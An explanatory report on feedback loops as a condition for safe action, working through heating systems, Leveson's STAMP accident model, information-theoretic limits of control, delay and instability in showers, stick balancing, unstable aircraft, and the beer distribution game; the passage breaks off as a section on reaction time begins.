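# Feedback loops as a precondition for safe action by humans and machines

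## The parts of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, sensing the result, comparing it with the goal, and acting again. A person adjusting a shower completes the cycle every few seconds, and an autopilot holding an aircraft level completes it many times a second. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies these loops, was developed for machines, but its vocabulary applies just as well to people, AI programs and companies. Feedback loops matter for safety because an agent that has done something harmful can correct it only if it learns what the action did in time.

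In this report, an agent is anything that chooses actions and carries them out, whether a person, a machine, an AI program or an organisation. The process is the part of the world the agent acts on, and the state is the process's actual condition at a given moment. Feedback is information about the state that reaches the agent and can change its next action. A thermometer in a cellar that nobody visits measures the state but provides no feedback, because nobody reads it.

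### Once round a heating system

In a house with a gas furnace, the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the living room has cooled to 18 °C. The goal is the 20 °C setting, which engineers call the set point. The sensor is a thermometer in the thermostat, which reads 18 °C. That reading goes into the internal model, which is what the agent takes the state to be and how it expects the process to respond to actions. A thermostat's model is just the latest temperature and a built-in assumption that burning gas warms the room. The decision is a rule that compares 18 with 20 and issues a command for heat. The actuator, here the gas valve and burner, turns the command into heat. The process is the room, which slowly warms, and the thermometer then supplies a new reading. When the reading reaches 20 °C, the rule turns the burner off.

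Meanwhile, disturbances affect the room. These are influences that the agent did not cause and may not have foreseen, such as a frost, an open window or a dozen guests.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) gives four conditions for controlling any process. The controller (her word for the agent) needs a goal, a way to affect the state, a model of the process, and a way to find out the state. People tend to overlook the model. Leveson says every controller has one, whether in software or in somebody's head, and that models range from a thermostat's, with one or two variables, to air traffic control's, with a very large number.

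The people in the house also have an internal model of the heating, and it is often wrong. Kempton (1986) interviewed Americans about their heating and found two folk theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. In the valve theory, the dial works like the knob on a gas stove, so a higher setting makes heat come faster. The valve theory is false, but Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held it and wrote that it may serve them very well from day to day. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found distinct and inaccurate models of how home heating works. A wrong model need not cause trouble at once. Somebody who comes home cold and turns the dial to 28 still gets a warm room, and the error shows only if they forget to turn the dial back.

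### Acting with feedback and without it

A heater on a timer that runs for twenty minutes every hour, whatever the temperature, is an open-loop system because it acts without feedback. The thermostat uses feedback, which makes it a closed-loop system. Open-loop control is simple and cheap, and it works where the process is predictable. The textbook chapter *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* gives the usual reasons for preferring a closed loop: feedback makes the result less sensitive to outside disturbances and to changes in the system itself. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) attributes the need for feedback to uncertainty.

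A little arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Imagine a heater whose output is proportional to the shortfall between the set point S and the room temperature T. (Most household thermostats only switch on and off, but the sums are easier this way.) Once things settle, the room is warmer than the outdoors by whatever the heater contributes:

T = T_out + g(S − T), and therefore T = (T_out + gS) / (1 + g)

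Here T_out is the outdoor temperature and g, the gain, is how many degrees of warming the heater supplies for each degree of shortfall. If T_out is 0 °C, S is 20 °C and g is 9, the room settles at 18 °C. It stays two degrees short because this sort of heater runs only when there is a shortfall.

The room next door has an open-loop heater set to supply a constant 18 degrees of warming, so it also stands at 18 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to −10 °C, the open-loop room drops to 8 °C and the closed-loop room to 17 °C, because the loop divides the disturbance by 1 + g. If instead the weather holds and both heaters lose half their power to clogged burners, the open-loop room drops to 9 °C and the closed-loop room to about 16.4 °C. The loop reduces both errors without anyone having to predict the cold or the clog. A higher gain would reduce them further, but when the loop contains a delay,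 a high gain can also make the temperature swing.

Feedforward means acting on a forecast of a disturbance before the disturbance changes the state. A thermometer on the outside wall could trigger more heating as soon as the frost arrives, while the living room is still warm. This saves time but depends entirely on the model. If the designer underestimated how fast the house loses heat, the extra heating might cover only 8 of the 10 degrees, and an outdoor thermometer could not detect the missing 2. Adding the feedback loop from the example above cuts that error to 0.2 degrees, which is why engineers often use the two together. Leveson mentions feedforward mainly as a way to cope with late or missing feedback.

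### Correcting and self-reinforcing feedback

The feedback described so far is correcting feedback (engineers call it negative), in which the response opposes the deviation. If two wires in the thermostat were reversed, so that a warm room turned the heat on, the same parts would produce self-reinforcing feedback, in which each response enlarges the deviation that prompted it. Engineers also use "feedback" for loops within a process that involve no agent. In a runaway chemical reaction, for example, heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat.

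In 2014 such a reaction destroyed a reactor at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Leveson describes the accident in her 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst pellets, producing gas and raising the pressure. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat.

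That decision made a person part of the runaway loop. It was reasonable, though, because everyone involved, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's larger theory is that accidents in general look like this. Safety engineers traditionally treated an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks, which breaks the next, until somebody gets hurt. They responded by making parts more reliable and putting barriers between the links. In Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a control problem. Certain constraints have to hold, such as a pressure limit in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when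 the controls fail to enforce them. Broken parts can cause that failure, but Leveson points out that the protective devices at Moerdijk worked as designed.

On this view, the trouble is very often an internal model that no longer matches the process. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, which was when its software was supposed to shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a signal. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not include it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. In another of Leveson's examples, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

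Leveson says that accidents "most often" come from such mismatches, especially accidents in which no single part failed, but she supports this with cases, not a count. STAMP's definition of control is also so broad, taking in regulation, insurance and workplace culture, that it is hard to imagine an accident it could not describe. Since that makes STAMP hard to refute, a better test is whether people who use it find hazards that others miss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, report that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, and more. They developed STPA, though, and in 2026 Leveson wrote that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the most common method in the process industry. The one she rates highest concerned a fertilizer plant, where an experienced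 HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

Analysts use STPA to examine how each command in a system could lead to a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas identify four ways this can happen. Their running example is the automatic brake on an airliner, but commands to the furnace can lead to hazards in equivalent ways.

| The command is... | Airliner: "brake" | Furnace: "burn gas" |
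|---|---|---|
| not given | no braking after landing, though the crew armed the system | no heat during a hard frost, and the pipes freeze |
| given when unsafe | braking during a normal takeoff | burning while something blocks the vent |
| given too early, too late or out of order | braking starts too long after touchdown | gas flows well before the igniter lights |
| stopped too soon or applied too long | brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | the burner runs on in a room that is already hot |

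Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. That claim depends partly on stretching "given when unsafe" to cover a command of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking that pulls the aircraft to one side. The list is useful because the analyst has to name a context to use it. Whether a brake command is safe depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off, and an agent can tell which only through its internal model and the feedback that keeps the model current.

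In one case from the handbook, missing feedback led pilots to apply a command for too long. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a university's flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, as a car does, but the simulator's software left out that movement. Without it, the pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. The handbook recommends restoring the dip rather than retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

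### Harm outside the loop

Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The thermostat measures temperature, so it can keep a room from getting too cold or too hot. It has no sensor for carbon monoxide, the poisonous gas that a furnace makes when it burns fuel incompletely. If the vent also leaks, this gas enters the house while the temperature reading stays normal. The thermostat keeps turning on the furnace to hold the living room at 20 °C, which adds more gas.

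The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Residential Gas Furnaces and Boilers* (2023), a proposed US rule, links gas furnaces and boilers to 539 carbon monoxide deaths between 2000 and 2019. The American industry standards it reviews require a furnace to stay under 400 parts per million of carbon monoxide in a laboratory test and to shut off when its vent is completely blocked. But they do not cover a partly blocked or disconnected vent, and they do not require the furnace to measure carbon monoxide once it is in somebody's home. The Commission found that people die even where the furnace meets every standard.

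Its proposal would add a second feedback loop to the furnace, with a different goal and sensor from the thermostat's. The furnace would monitor its own exhaust and either shut down or adjust its burning when carbon monoxide averaged at least 500 parts per million for 15 minutes, or at least 150 for an hour. Japanese and European standards already require something similar. American manufacturers had objected that no sensor would last the twenty years a furnace does, and the sensors tested for the Consumer Product Safety Commission did fall short, with expected lives of 6.4 to 10 years. A feedback loop is only as reliable as its sensor, so someone has to maintain the sensor too.

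The heating system suggests that an agent can act safely only if it gets timely, accurate feedback about the harm in question. A carbon monoxide reading that arrives the next morning is too late, one from a worn-out sensor is inaccurate, and a temperature reading, however accurate, doesn't measure carbon monoxide. This claim goes further than Leveson does. STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, and Leveson and Thomas count barriers, interlocks and fail-safe design as control, some of which work without giving any agent feedback. A sealed vent pipe, for example, keeps carbon monoxide out of the bedroom whether or not anyone measures it. The claim may therefore be too strong, and testing it means asking which actions need such feedback and which can be made safe enough by physical design.

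## Why some actions cannot be made safe without observation

An electrician is about to work on the wiring of a cellar lamp, so the circuit has to be off. Each pull of a cord outside the cellar door reverses the switch. With the door shut, the electrician can't see the lamp or the marker that shows the switch's position, and on and off are equally likely. Pulling the cord leaves the circuit live half the time, the same as not pulling it. Pulling twice or tossing a coin to decide doesn't improve the odds. Opening the door and reading the marker shows the electrician whether to pull the cord.

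*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a theorem that covers cases like this and puts an upper limit on how much an agent can gain by looking before it acts. The paper's example is a single bit in a circuit that a controller may either leave or flip, which has the same structure as the cord and switch.

### Counting uncertainty in bits

The theorem measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of communication. If the state X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

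H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The cellar switch has two equally likely positions, so its entropy is 1 bit. It would be 2 bits with four equally likely positions and 3 bits with eight. If the electrician knew that the owner leaves the switch off nine times out of ten, the entropy would be about 0.47 bit. Once the position is certain, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

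I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Here H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. Touchette and Lloyd treat the sensor and the actuator as one device, so C stands for both the reading and the action that follows from it. A clear view of the marker reduces the electrician's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so it supplies 1 bit of information. A photograph of the cellar's back wall contains millions of bits of data but no information about the switch.

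### What a look can add

Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each ΔH is the drop in entropy from before an action to after it. ΔH_closed is the drop an agent achieves with feedback, and ΔH_open is the largest drop any action could achieve without it. With the cord, ΔH_open is zero, because leaving the switch alone and flipping it both keep the uncertainty the same. Acting at random can increase it. If the switch is off nine times out of ten, leaving it alone keeps the entropy at 0.47 bit, while tossing a coin to decide whether to pull raises it to 1 bit. With a clear view of the marker, I(X;C) is 1 bit and the electrician removes all the uncertainty.

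Now suppose the marker sometimes sticks and is right only 90 percent of the time. It supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit of information. An electrician who pulls the cord whenever the marker reads "on" ends up with the circuit off nine times out of ten. Uncertainty about the circuit falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bit, and this drop of 0.53 bit is the largest reduction the theorem allows for any use of this marker.

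Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem in their fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. An agent that has just taken a reading is in the same position as an agent acting blind, except that it has fewer possibilities to deal with, so its next action can lower the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open. On average, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open remains, and anybody who doesn't know the reading is at least that uncertain about the outcome. Subtracting this remainder from the original uncertainty, H(X), gives the theorem.

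One bit of observation can give an agent more than one bit of control, because ΔH_open is the best blind result from *any* starting point, including ones more favourable than the agent's own. For example, a cabinet might have 20 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a lever that turns them all off only if the agent moves it the right way, up or down, depending on a hidden latch. A blind push succeeds half the time and removes about 9 of the 20 bits of uncertainty about the switches. The latch's position is only one bit of information, but an agent that knows it can remove all 20. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses an example of this kind to show that there is no limit to how much control one bit can add. This is consistent with the theorem, since an agent that started out knowing the latch's position could remove all 20 bits without looking.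 The result is encouraging for safety, because a single warning light can help a great deal if it shows the operator which of two powerful actions to take.

### An action that works in every state

The house also has a circuit breaker. Pushing its lever down turns the circuit off whatever position the switch is in, so the electrician can do it without looking. The breaker sends both starting states to the same final state, so ΔH_open is now 1 bit, and looking first would not improve on that. Touchette and Lloyd point out that such an action needs no information about the starting state.

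| Action | Circuit was off | Circuit was on |
|---|---|---|
| leave the cord | safe | live |
| pull the cord | live | safe |
| push the breaker down | safe | safe |

An agent can act safely without feedback if at least one available action is safe in every possible state, which would appear in such a table as a row of "safe" entries. Otherwise it needs feedback. The theorem is about entropy and does not cover safety, so this is an inference from the example and not part of the proof.

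In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) consider a task in which one of two challenges arises at random and each needs a different response, so no fixed response succeeds more than half the time. They prove that a controller can keep its error rate down to ε only if the links from the world to the sensor, from the sensor to the action, and from the action to the result each carry at least 1 − H(ε) bits. An error rate of 10 percent requires at least 0.53 bits at each link, and 1 percent requires at least 0.92. The requirement does not apply if the challenge is predictable or if one response works for both challenges.

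The hard part in practice is knowing which states are possible. Touchette and Lloyd give the hand brake as an example of open-loop control, since it does the same thing whatever the car is doing. Pulling it is safe in any state a parked car is likely to be in, but not while driving on a wet motorway. At Moerdijk, old catalyst tests made adding heat look safe in every state the reactor could reach. Judging a blind action safe therefore depends on earlier observations, which can go out of date. Safety in every state is also a stricter standard than most engineers can meet. They may accept an action that is harmful only in very improbable states, and the risk of acting blind is then the probability of those states.

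### Designing the need away

Engineers have several ways of making a machine safe without relying on an operator to watch it, and all of them seem at first to contradict the claim that safe action needs feedback.

Inherently safe design is a true exception to the need for observation because it removes the hazard itself. An electric heater burns no fuel, so it can't fill a house with carbon monoxide. If the cellar lamp ran on 12 volts, the electrician would be in no danger of a serious shock whichever way the switch stood, and every row of the table would read "safe". The exception holds as long as nobody changes the design, for example by swapping in a 230-volt lamp.

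A fail-safe mechanism falls into a safe state when something breaks. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A spring in a gas valve can close it when the current fails. Such a mechanism works like the breaker, except that a physical force replaces the electrician's hand. It depends on one state being safe in all circumstances. A stationary train is safe almost anywhere, though not in a burning tunnel. A furnace with its gas shut off can't poison anyone, but in a hard frost the pipes may freeze. An airliner at cruising height has no equivalent safe state, which is one reason aviation depends so heavily on instruments.

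An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open, because a switch senses the door and keeps the oven off. The interlock is therefore a small feedback loop rather than a substitute for feedback. The cook doesn't have to check the door, but somebody has to make sure the switch still works.

### Keeping a state safe

Touchette and Lloyd's inequality covers one observation followed by one action, such as pushing the breaker down. Most control goes on for hours or years while disturbances keep arriving, but the inequality's extension to several steps is much less useful. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the extension "very weak" because it guarantees only that at least one strategy obeys the limit.

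Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, found a limit for this continuing kind. An agent has to take in information at least as fast as uncertainty would start to grow if it stopped controlling. One of their examples is a bit that flips by itself at a rate γ, like a cellar switch with a loose contact. To keep it in the right position a fraction ρ of the time, an agent that corrects it by flipping it back needs at least

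(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ / (1 − ρ))

bits per unit of time. If the switch flips once an hour on average, keeping it off 70 percent of the time takes about half a bit an hour. For 90 percent the figure is 2.5 bits, and for 99 percent it is 6.5. One good look at the start won't do, because readings age. After half an hour, the reading is right only about 68 percent of the time and is worth a tenth of a bit.

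The limit depends on what the process would do if left alone, so design can lower it. A spring that tends to pull the switch back to off would reduce the information the agent needs. Physical design can provide rough safety without feedback, but precision requires it. Leighton and colleagues also modelled a jittering particle in a landscape shaped like a sombrero. The upturned brim stops the particle from wandering away even with no control, but holding it near a chosen point takes information, and holding it closer takes more.

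If information arrives more slowly than the task demands, nothing else in the loop can make up for it, including a better decision rule or a stronger actuator. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies this older theory to AI agents, makes this point about regulators in general.

### Which states the agent can tell apart

Suppose the marker has fallen off and the electrician opens the door to look at the lamp. If the lamp is lit, the circuit is live, but if it is dark, either the circuit is off or the bulb is dead. Observability means that an agent can work out the state from the signals it receives, which the electrician can't do when the lamp is dark. Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly observable when no two states produce the same reading, so that H(X|C) is zero.

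If one bulb in ten is dead, the lamp supplies about 0.76 bit, more than the sticky marker did. A dark lamp is still a poor basis for touching the wires, because one in eleven is on a live circuit. The electrician could use another instrument, or experiment by keeping the door open and pulling the cord. If the lamp comes on, the bulb works, and one more pull is certain to turn the circuit off. If it stays dark through two pulls, the bulb is dead and the electrician needs a voltage tester. Control engineers generally use "observability" in this wider sense, in which an agent combines a series of signals with its internal model of how the process responds.

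An agent only has to distinguish between states that call for different actions. The electrician, for example, doesn't need to know the wattage of the bulb. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that full information about a very large system is bound to overwhelm an observer, who should aim for partial knowledge that is enough for the purpose. The danger is that whoever decides beforehand which distinctions matter may leave out an important one, as the designers of the household thermostat did with carbon monoxide.

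### Having enough responses

Observation is no use to an agent that has nothing to do about what it observes. If the cord jams, the electrician can see perfectly well that the circuit is live and can't change it from there. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions, usually on the same logarithmic scale as entropy. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, gives the law as

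V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the agent's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in whatever the agent is trying to hold steady. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances passively, such as house insulation. With eight kinds of disturbance (3 bits), two possible responses (1 bit) and buffering worth 1 bit, at least 1 bit of variety remains, so the outcome varies between at least two values.

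People often quote a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica rejects this version because it leaves out K, the buffering term. It gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment even though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements. Inherently safe design is a form of buffering, so it reduces the number of responses an agent needs.

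The law also limits Touchette and Lloyd's I(X;C). An agent with two possible actions can use at most 1 bit of information about the state at each step, however good its sensors are.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply the law to heating. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If an installer has configured a strong boiler never to run at full power, the unused power doesn't help in a blizzard. Similarly, having a safe response available doesn't help an agent whose decision rule never selects it.

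### Certain and still wrong

Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy only "a prerequisite to control". Entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which state is most likely. Suppose someone fitted the cellar marker upside down, so that it is wrong every time. It still supplies a full bit of information, because an electrician who knew about the mistake could read it in reverse. An electrician who trusts it will always turn the circuit on or leave it on, so the final entropy is zero even though the wires are live.

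Safety can also require less than certainty. A living room's temperature can drift unpredictably between 17 and 23 °C, and so have high entropy, without harming anyone. Safety requires keeping the state away from harmful values, which may or may not involve making it predictable. The number of bits an agent receives therefore measures how much control it could have, but the outcome also depends on its goal and its internal model.

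LuValle and colleagues simulated controllers on their two-challenge task, with errors of 10 percent in the sensor, 5 percent in the internal channel and 10 percent in the actuator, and gave each controller 100,000 trials. A controller that answered each challenge correctly, as far as the noise allowed, succeeded 78.8 percent of the time. Another that received the same information but did the opposite succeeded 21.2 percent of the time. A controller that ignored its sensor and acted at random succeeded about 50 percent of the time. When the researchers reduced the noise, the first controller improved and the inverted one got worse.

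## How delay turns correction into harm

A controller that follows a sensible rule can still do harm by pushing a process the wrong way if its information is old. Delay is the time from a change in the process until the controller's response takes effect, including the time spent sensing, deciding and acting.

A bather finds the shower 10 degrees too hot. At each step, the bather multiplies the last known error by a number k and turns the temperature down by the result. With k = 1.2, each correction goes slightly too far, but the error still shrinks if the bather feels each change at once, going from 10 to −2 (2 degrees too cold) and then to 0.4.

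Now suppose the water takes one step to travel from the tap to the shower head, so the bather feels the temperature the tap had one step earlier. The first correction comes a step late and brings the water at the tap to −2. But the bather still feels water that is 10 degrees too hot and subtracts another 12, which brings the water at the tap to −14.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
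|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2, no delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1.2, one step late | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |
| k = 0.5, one step late | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second row uses the same rule as the first, but for part of each cycle it pushes in the direction of the error, so the feedback becomes self-reinforcing. The error dies away only if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a one-step delay, and below about 0.62 with a two-step delay. For a delay of d steps the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.15 for ten steps. An agent with old information therefore has to make smaller corrections. With a one-step delay, even k = 0.5 makes the water run a little cold before it settles, and the bather would have to lower k to 0.25 to avoid any overshoot.

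### Processes that run away

Small corrections work in the shower because the water stays at whatever temperature the bather leaves it. Some processes drift further from the goal on their own. If an uncorrected error grows by half at every step, k has to be above 0.5 to shrink it, and with a one-step delay k still has to be below 1. If the error doubles at every step, k would have to be both above 1 and below 1, so no value works.

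A cleverer rule can do better than this one, but only up to a point. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculate that point for a person balancing a stick upright on one palm. A small tilt grows exponentially at the rate

p = √(g/L)

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the effective length, two-thirds of the stick's real length. A short stick falls faster, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. (Weight hardly matters. By their calculation a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is harder to hold up.)

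A person balancing a stick by eye always misjudges its position slightly. Leong and Doyle prove that, at the worst frequency, the resulting wobble is at least e^(τp) times as large as the error, where τ is the delay and p is the exponential rate at which a tilt grows. A tilt grows by the same factor before the hand can respond to it.

| Real length | Effective length | τ = 0.2 s | τ = 0.3 s | τ = 0.5 s |
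|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 37.5 cm | 25 cm | 3.5 | 6.5 | 23 |
| 15 cm | 10 cm | 7.2 | 20 | 141 |

A delay of 0.3 seconds is considered typical for a person, and 0.2 unrealistically fast. No decision rule in the brain can reduce the delay below these figures. Practice may help, because trained people generally have a shorter delay.

The table assumes that the person watches the top of the stick. The same formulas give figures nearly six times as large if the person can see only a point a third of the way up, so poor sensing can do more harm than a slow reaction.

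Leong and Doyle's model, which they call "grossly oversimplified", assumes a fixed delay. In *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018), Suzuki, Lubashevsky and Zgonnikov measured how long people took to react to a virtual stick that appeared leaning left or right at random. The average delays for eight students ranged from 0.29 to 0.41 seconds, and each student's delays typically varied by about a third of their average. Since the bound grows exponentially with the delay τ, the average delay can understate the effect of a few slow reactions.

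### Bode's integral and two aircraft

In the shower example, k = 0.5 works well with a one-step delay if the disturbances are slow. When the hot supply drifts up and down every 60 steps, the bather's corrections reduce the swings to about a fifth of their size, but when it does so every six steps, the corrections double the swings.

The engineer Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that feedback always involves a trade of this kind. The sensitivity at each frequency is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with the loop to its effect without it. The loop reduces the effect where the ratio is below 1 and amplifies it where the ratio is above 1. Bode's integral adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all frequencies. For a stable process the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency is offset by an equal worsening at others. For a process that runs away the total is positive, and it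 rises with the growth rate.

In a 1989 lecture, "Respect the Unstable", printed as Stein (2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The dirt has to pile up below what Stein calls the available bandwidth, the frequency up to which sensors, computers and moving parts follow commands faithfully. Without that limit, the designer could spread the dirt negligibly thin over an endless range of high frequencies. For a person balancing a stick, Stein puts the limit at about 2 cycles per second.

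His main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed for the sake of efficiency, which made it violently unstable at lower speeds, with a growth rate of 6 per second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. The smallest possible peak in the sensitivity follows from Bode's integral:

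peak = exp((πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ)

Here Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the designers want good performance and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. For the X-29 these were 3 and 40 radians per second, so the peak could not be lower than about 1.7. Military rules required the loop to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, but the best loop Stein could construct tolerated 35. Several design teams had argued over whose mistake this was before they agreed that no controller could meet the standard. The aircraft flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29's was less than seven times.

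NASA has since repeated Stein's calculation with detailed models of the aircraft. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer computed the integral for one control loop at three levels of completeness. The peak's position and height changed each time, but the total stayed the same. Stein's bandwidth figure of 40 also held up, though Grauer explained it differently. Stein had attributed it to fuselage bending and computer speed, and treated it as a fixed property of the hardware. Grauer found that it came mainly from the actuators interacting with the control law, which means it depended partly on the designers' choices. When Grauer applied the method to the newer X-59, using hardware figures alone gave results that were too optimistic. Stein's calculation is useful for identifying impossible requirements early, but it is too rough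 for designing an aircraft.

The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, in one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. Press reports at the time suggested that the control hardware had worked. The problem was the speed of the control surfaces, which could keep up with small commands but fell behind large ones even when moving at full speed. Falling behind in this way has much the same effect as a longer delay. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with such a speed limit, the aircraft recovers from moderate commands, with a large overshoot, but diverges when the command is slightly larger. Investigators attributed the Gripen accident to oscillations of this kind. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, and only the next redesign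 succeeded.

### Moving and waiting

People who work through a long delay often discover the gentle strategy for themselves. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to know whether an operator on Earth could work a robot arm on the Moon with a round-trip signal delay of several seconds. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) covered one simple task, and *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) covered complex ones. Ferrell used a basic manipulator that could move in two directions and grip, and added a delay between the operator's controls and the remote hand.

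Without being told to, most operators made a short movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next. Each movement was open-loop, but the operators got feedback at every pause. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could use trials without a delay to predict how long a job would take with one. Each wait adds roughly one delay, so a 10-second job that needs five waits would take about 27.5 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

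*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested this on a more capable arm, which copied the operator's arm and hand movements. A videotape ran through two recorders 26 inches apart, so the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late. Subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, each in a large and a small version. Time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the final positioning, where precision mattered most, took up a larger share of it. The study had only three subjects, but *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983) also found that time rose linearly with delay while accuracy did not suffer. Pennington's operators began alternating between moving and waiting at a delay of only a quarter of a second.

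### Orders already on the way

Ferrell's operators could safely wait because the blocks stayed where they were. People do much worse in a supply chain, where customers keep arriving. Sterman (1987) analysed a board game about beer in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive after an order, or three at the factory. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees customer demand, which is four cases a week at first and eight from week 5.

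That single step up was the only disturbance, yet every team produced waves. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Stocks ran out, and the worst backlog averaged 35 cases. Stocks then piled up to an average peak of 40. Costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that a computer ran with the same limited information. Sterman used only 11 of 48 games, with 44 players, because the other teams had made bookkeeping errors. Since the games with the largest swings tended to have the most errors, the results probably understate how badly people played.

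To find the cause, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders. The rule assumes that a player orders enough to replace expected sales and make up some fraction of any shortfall in stock. When calculating the shortfall, it gives beer already on order a weight between zero (forgotten) and one (fully counted). The average weight was 0.34, and only five players had a weight above two-thirds. Sterman compares the players to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not come.

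One factory manager, on a team called Grizzly, ignored the beer already on order and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week. Because deliveries took three weeks, the manager ordered the missing beer almost twice over, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. The factory manager on the Suds team counted everything on order and made up only about a third of the shortfall at a time. That factory's orders varied less than its distributor's, which peaked at 50 cases a week.

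In Sterman's simulations, the best rule of this type made up the whole shortfall every week, as long as it fully counted the beer on order. Correcting quickly was therefore not the mistake. The bather can solve the problem in the same way, just by remembering having already subtracted 12. With k still at 1.2 and the water still one step late, the errors become 10, 10, −2 and 0.4.

When Sterman asked the players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They had mistaken the effects of their own orders for an outside disturbance. Many thought better forecasting was the solution, but even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped a player who forgot to count the beer already on order.

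### The time budget

For an agent to prevent harm by reacting to it, the reaction has to fit into the time available:

sensing + deciding + acting < time until the harm becomes serious

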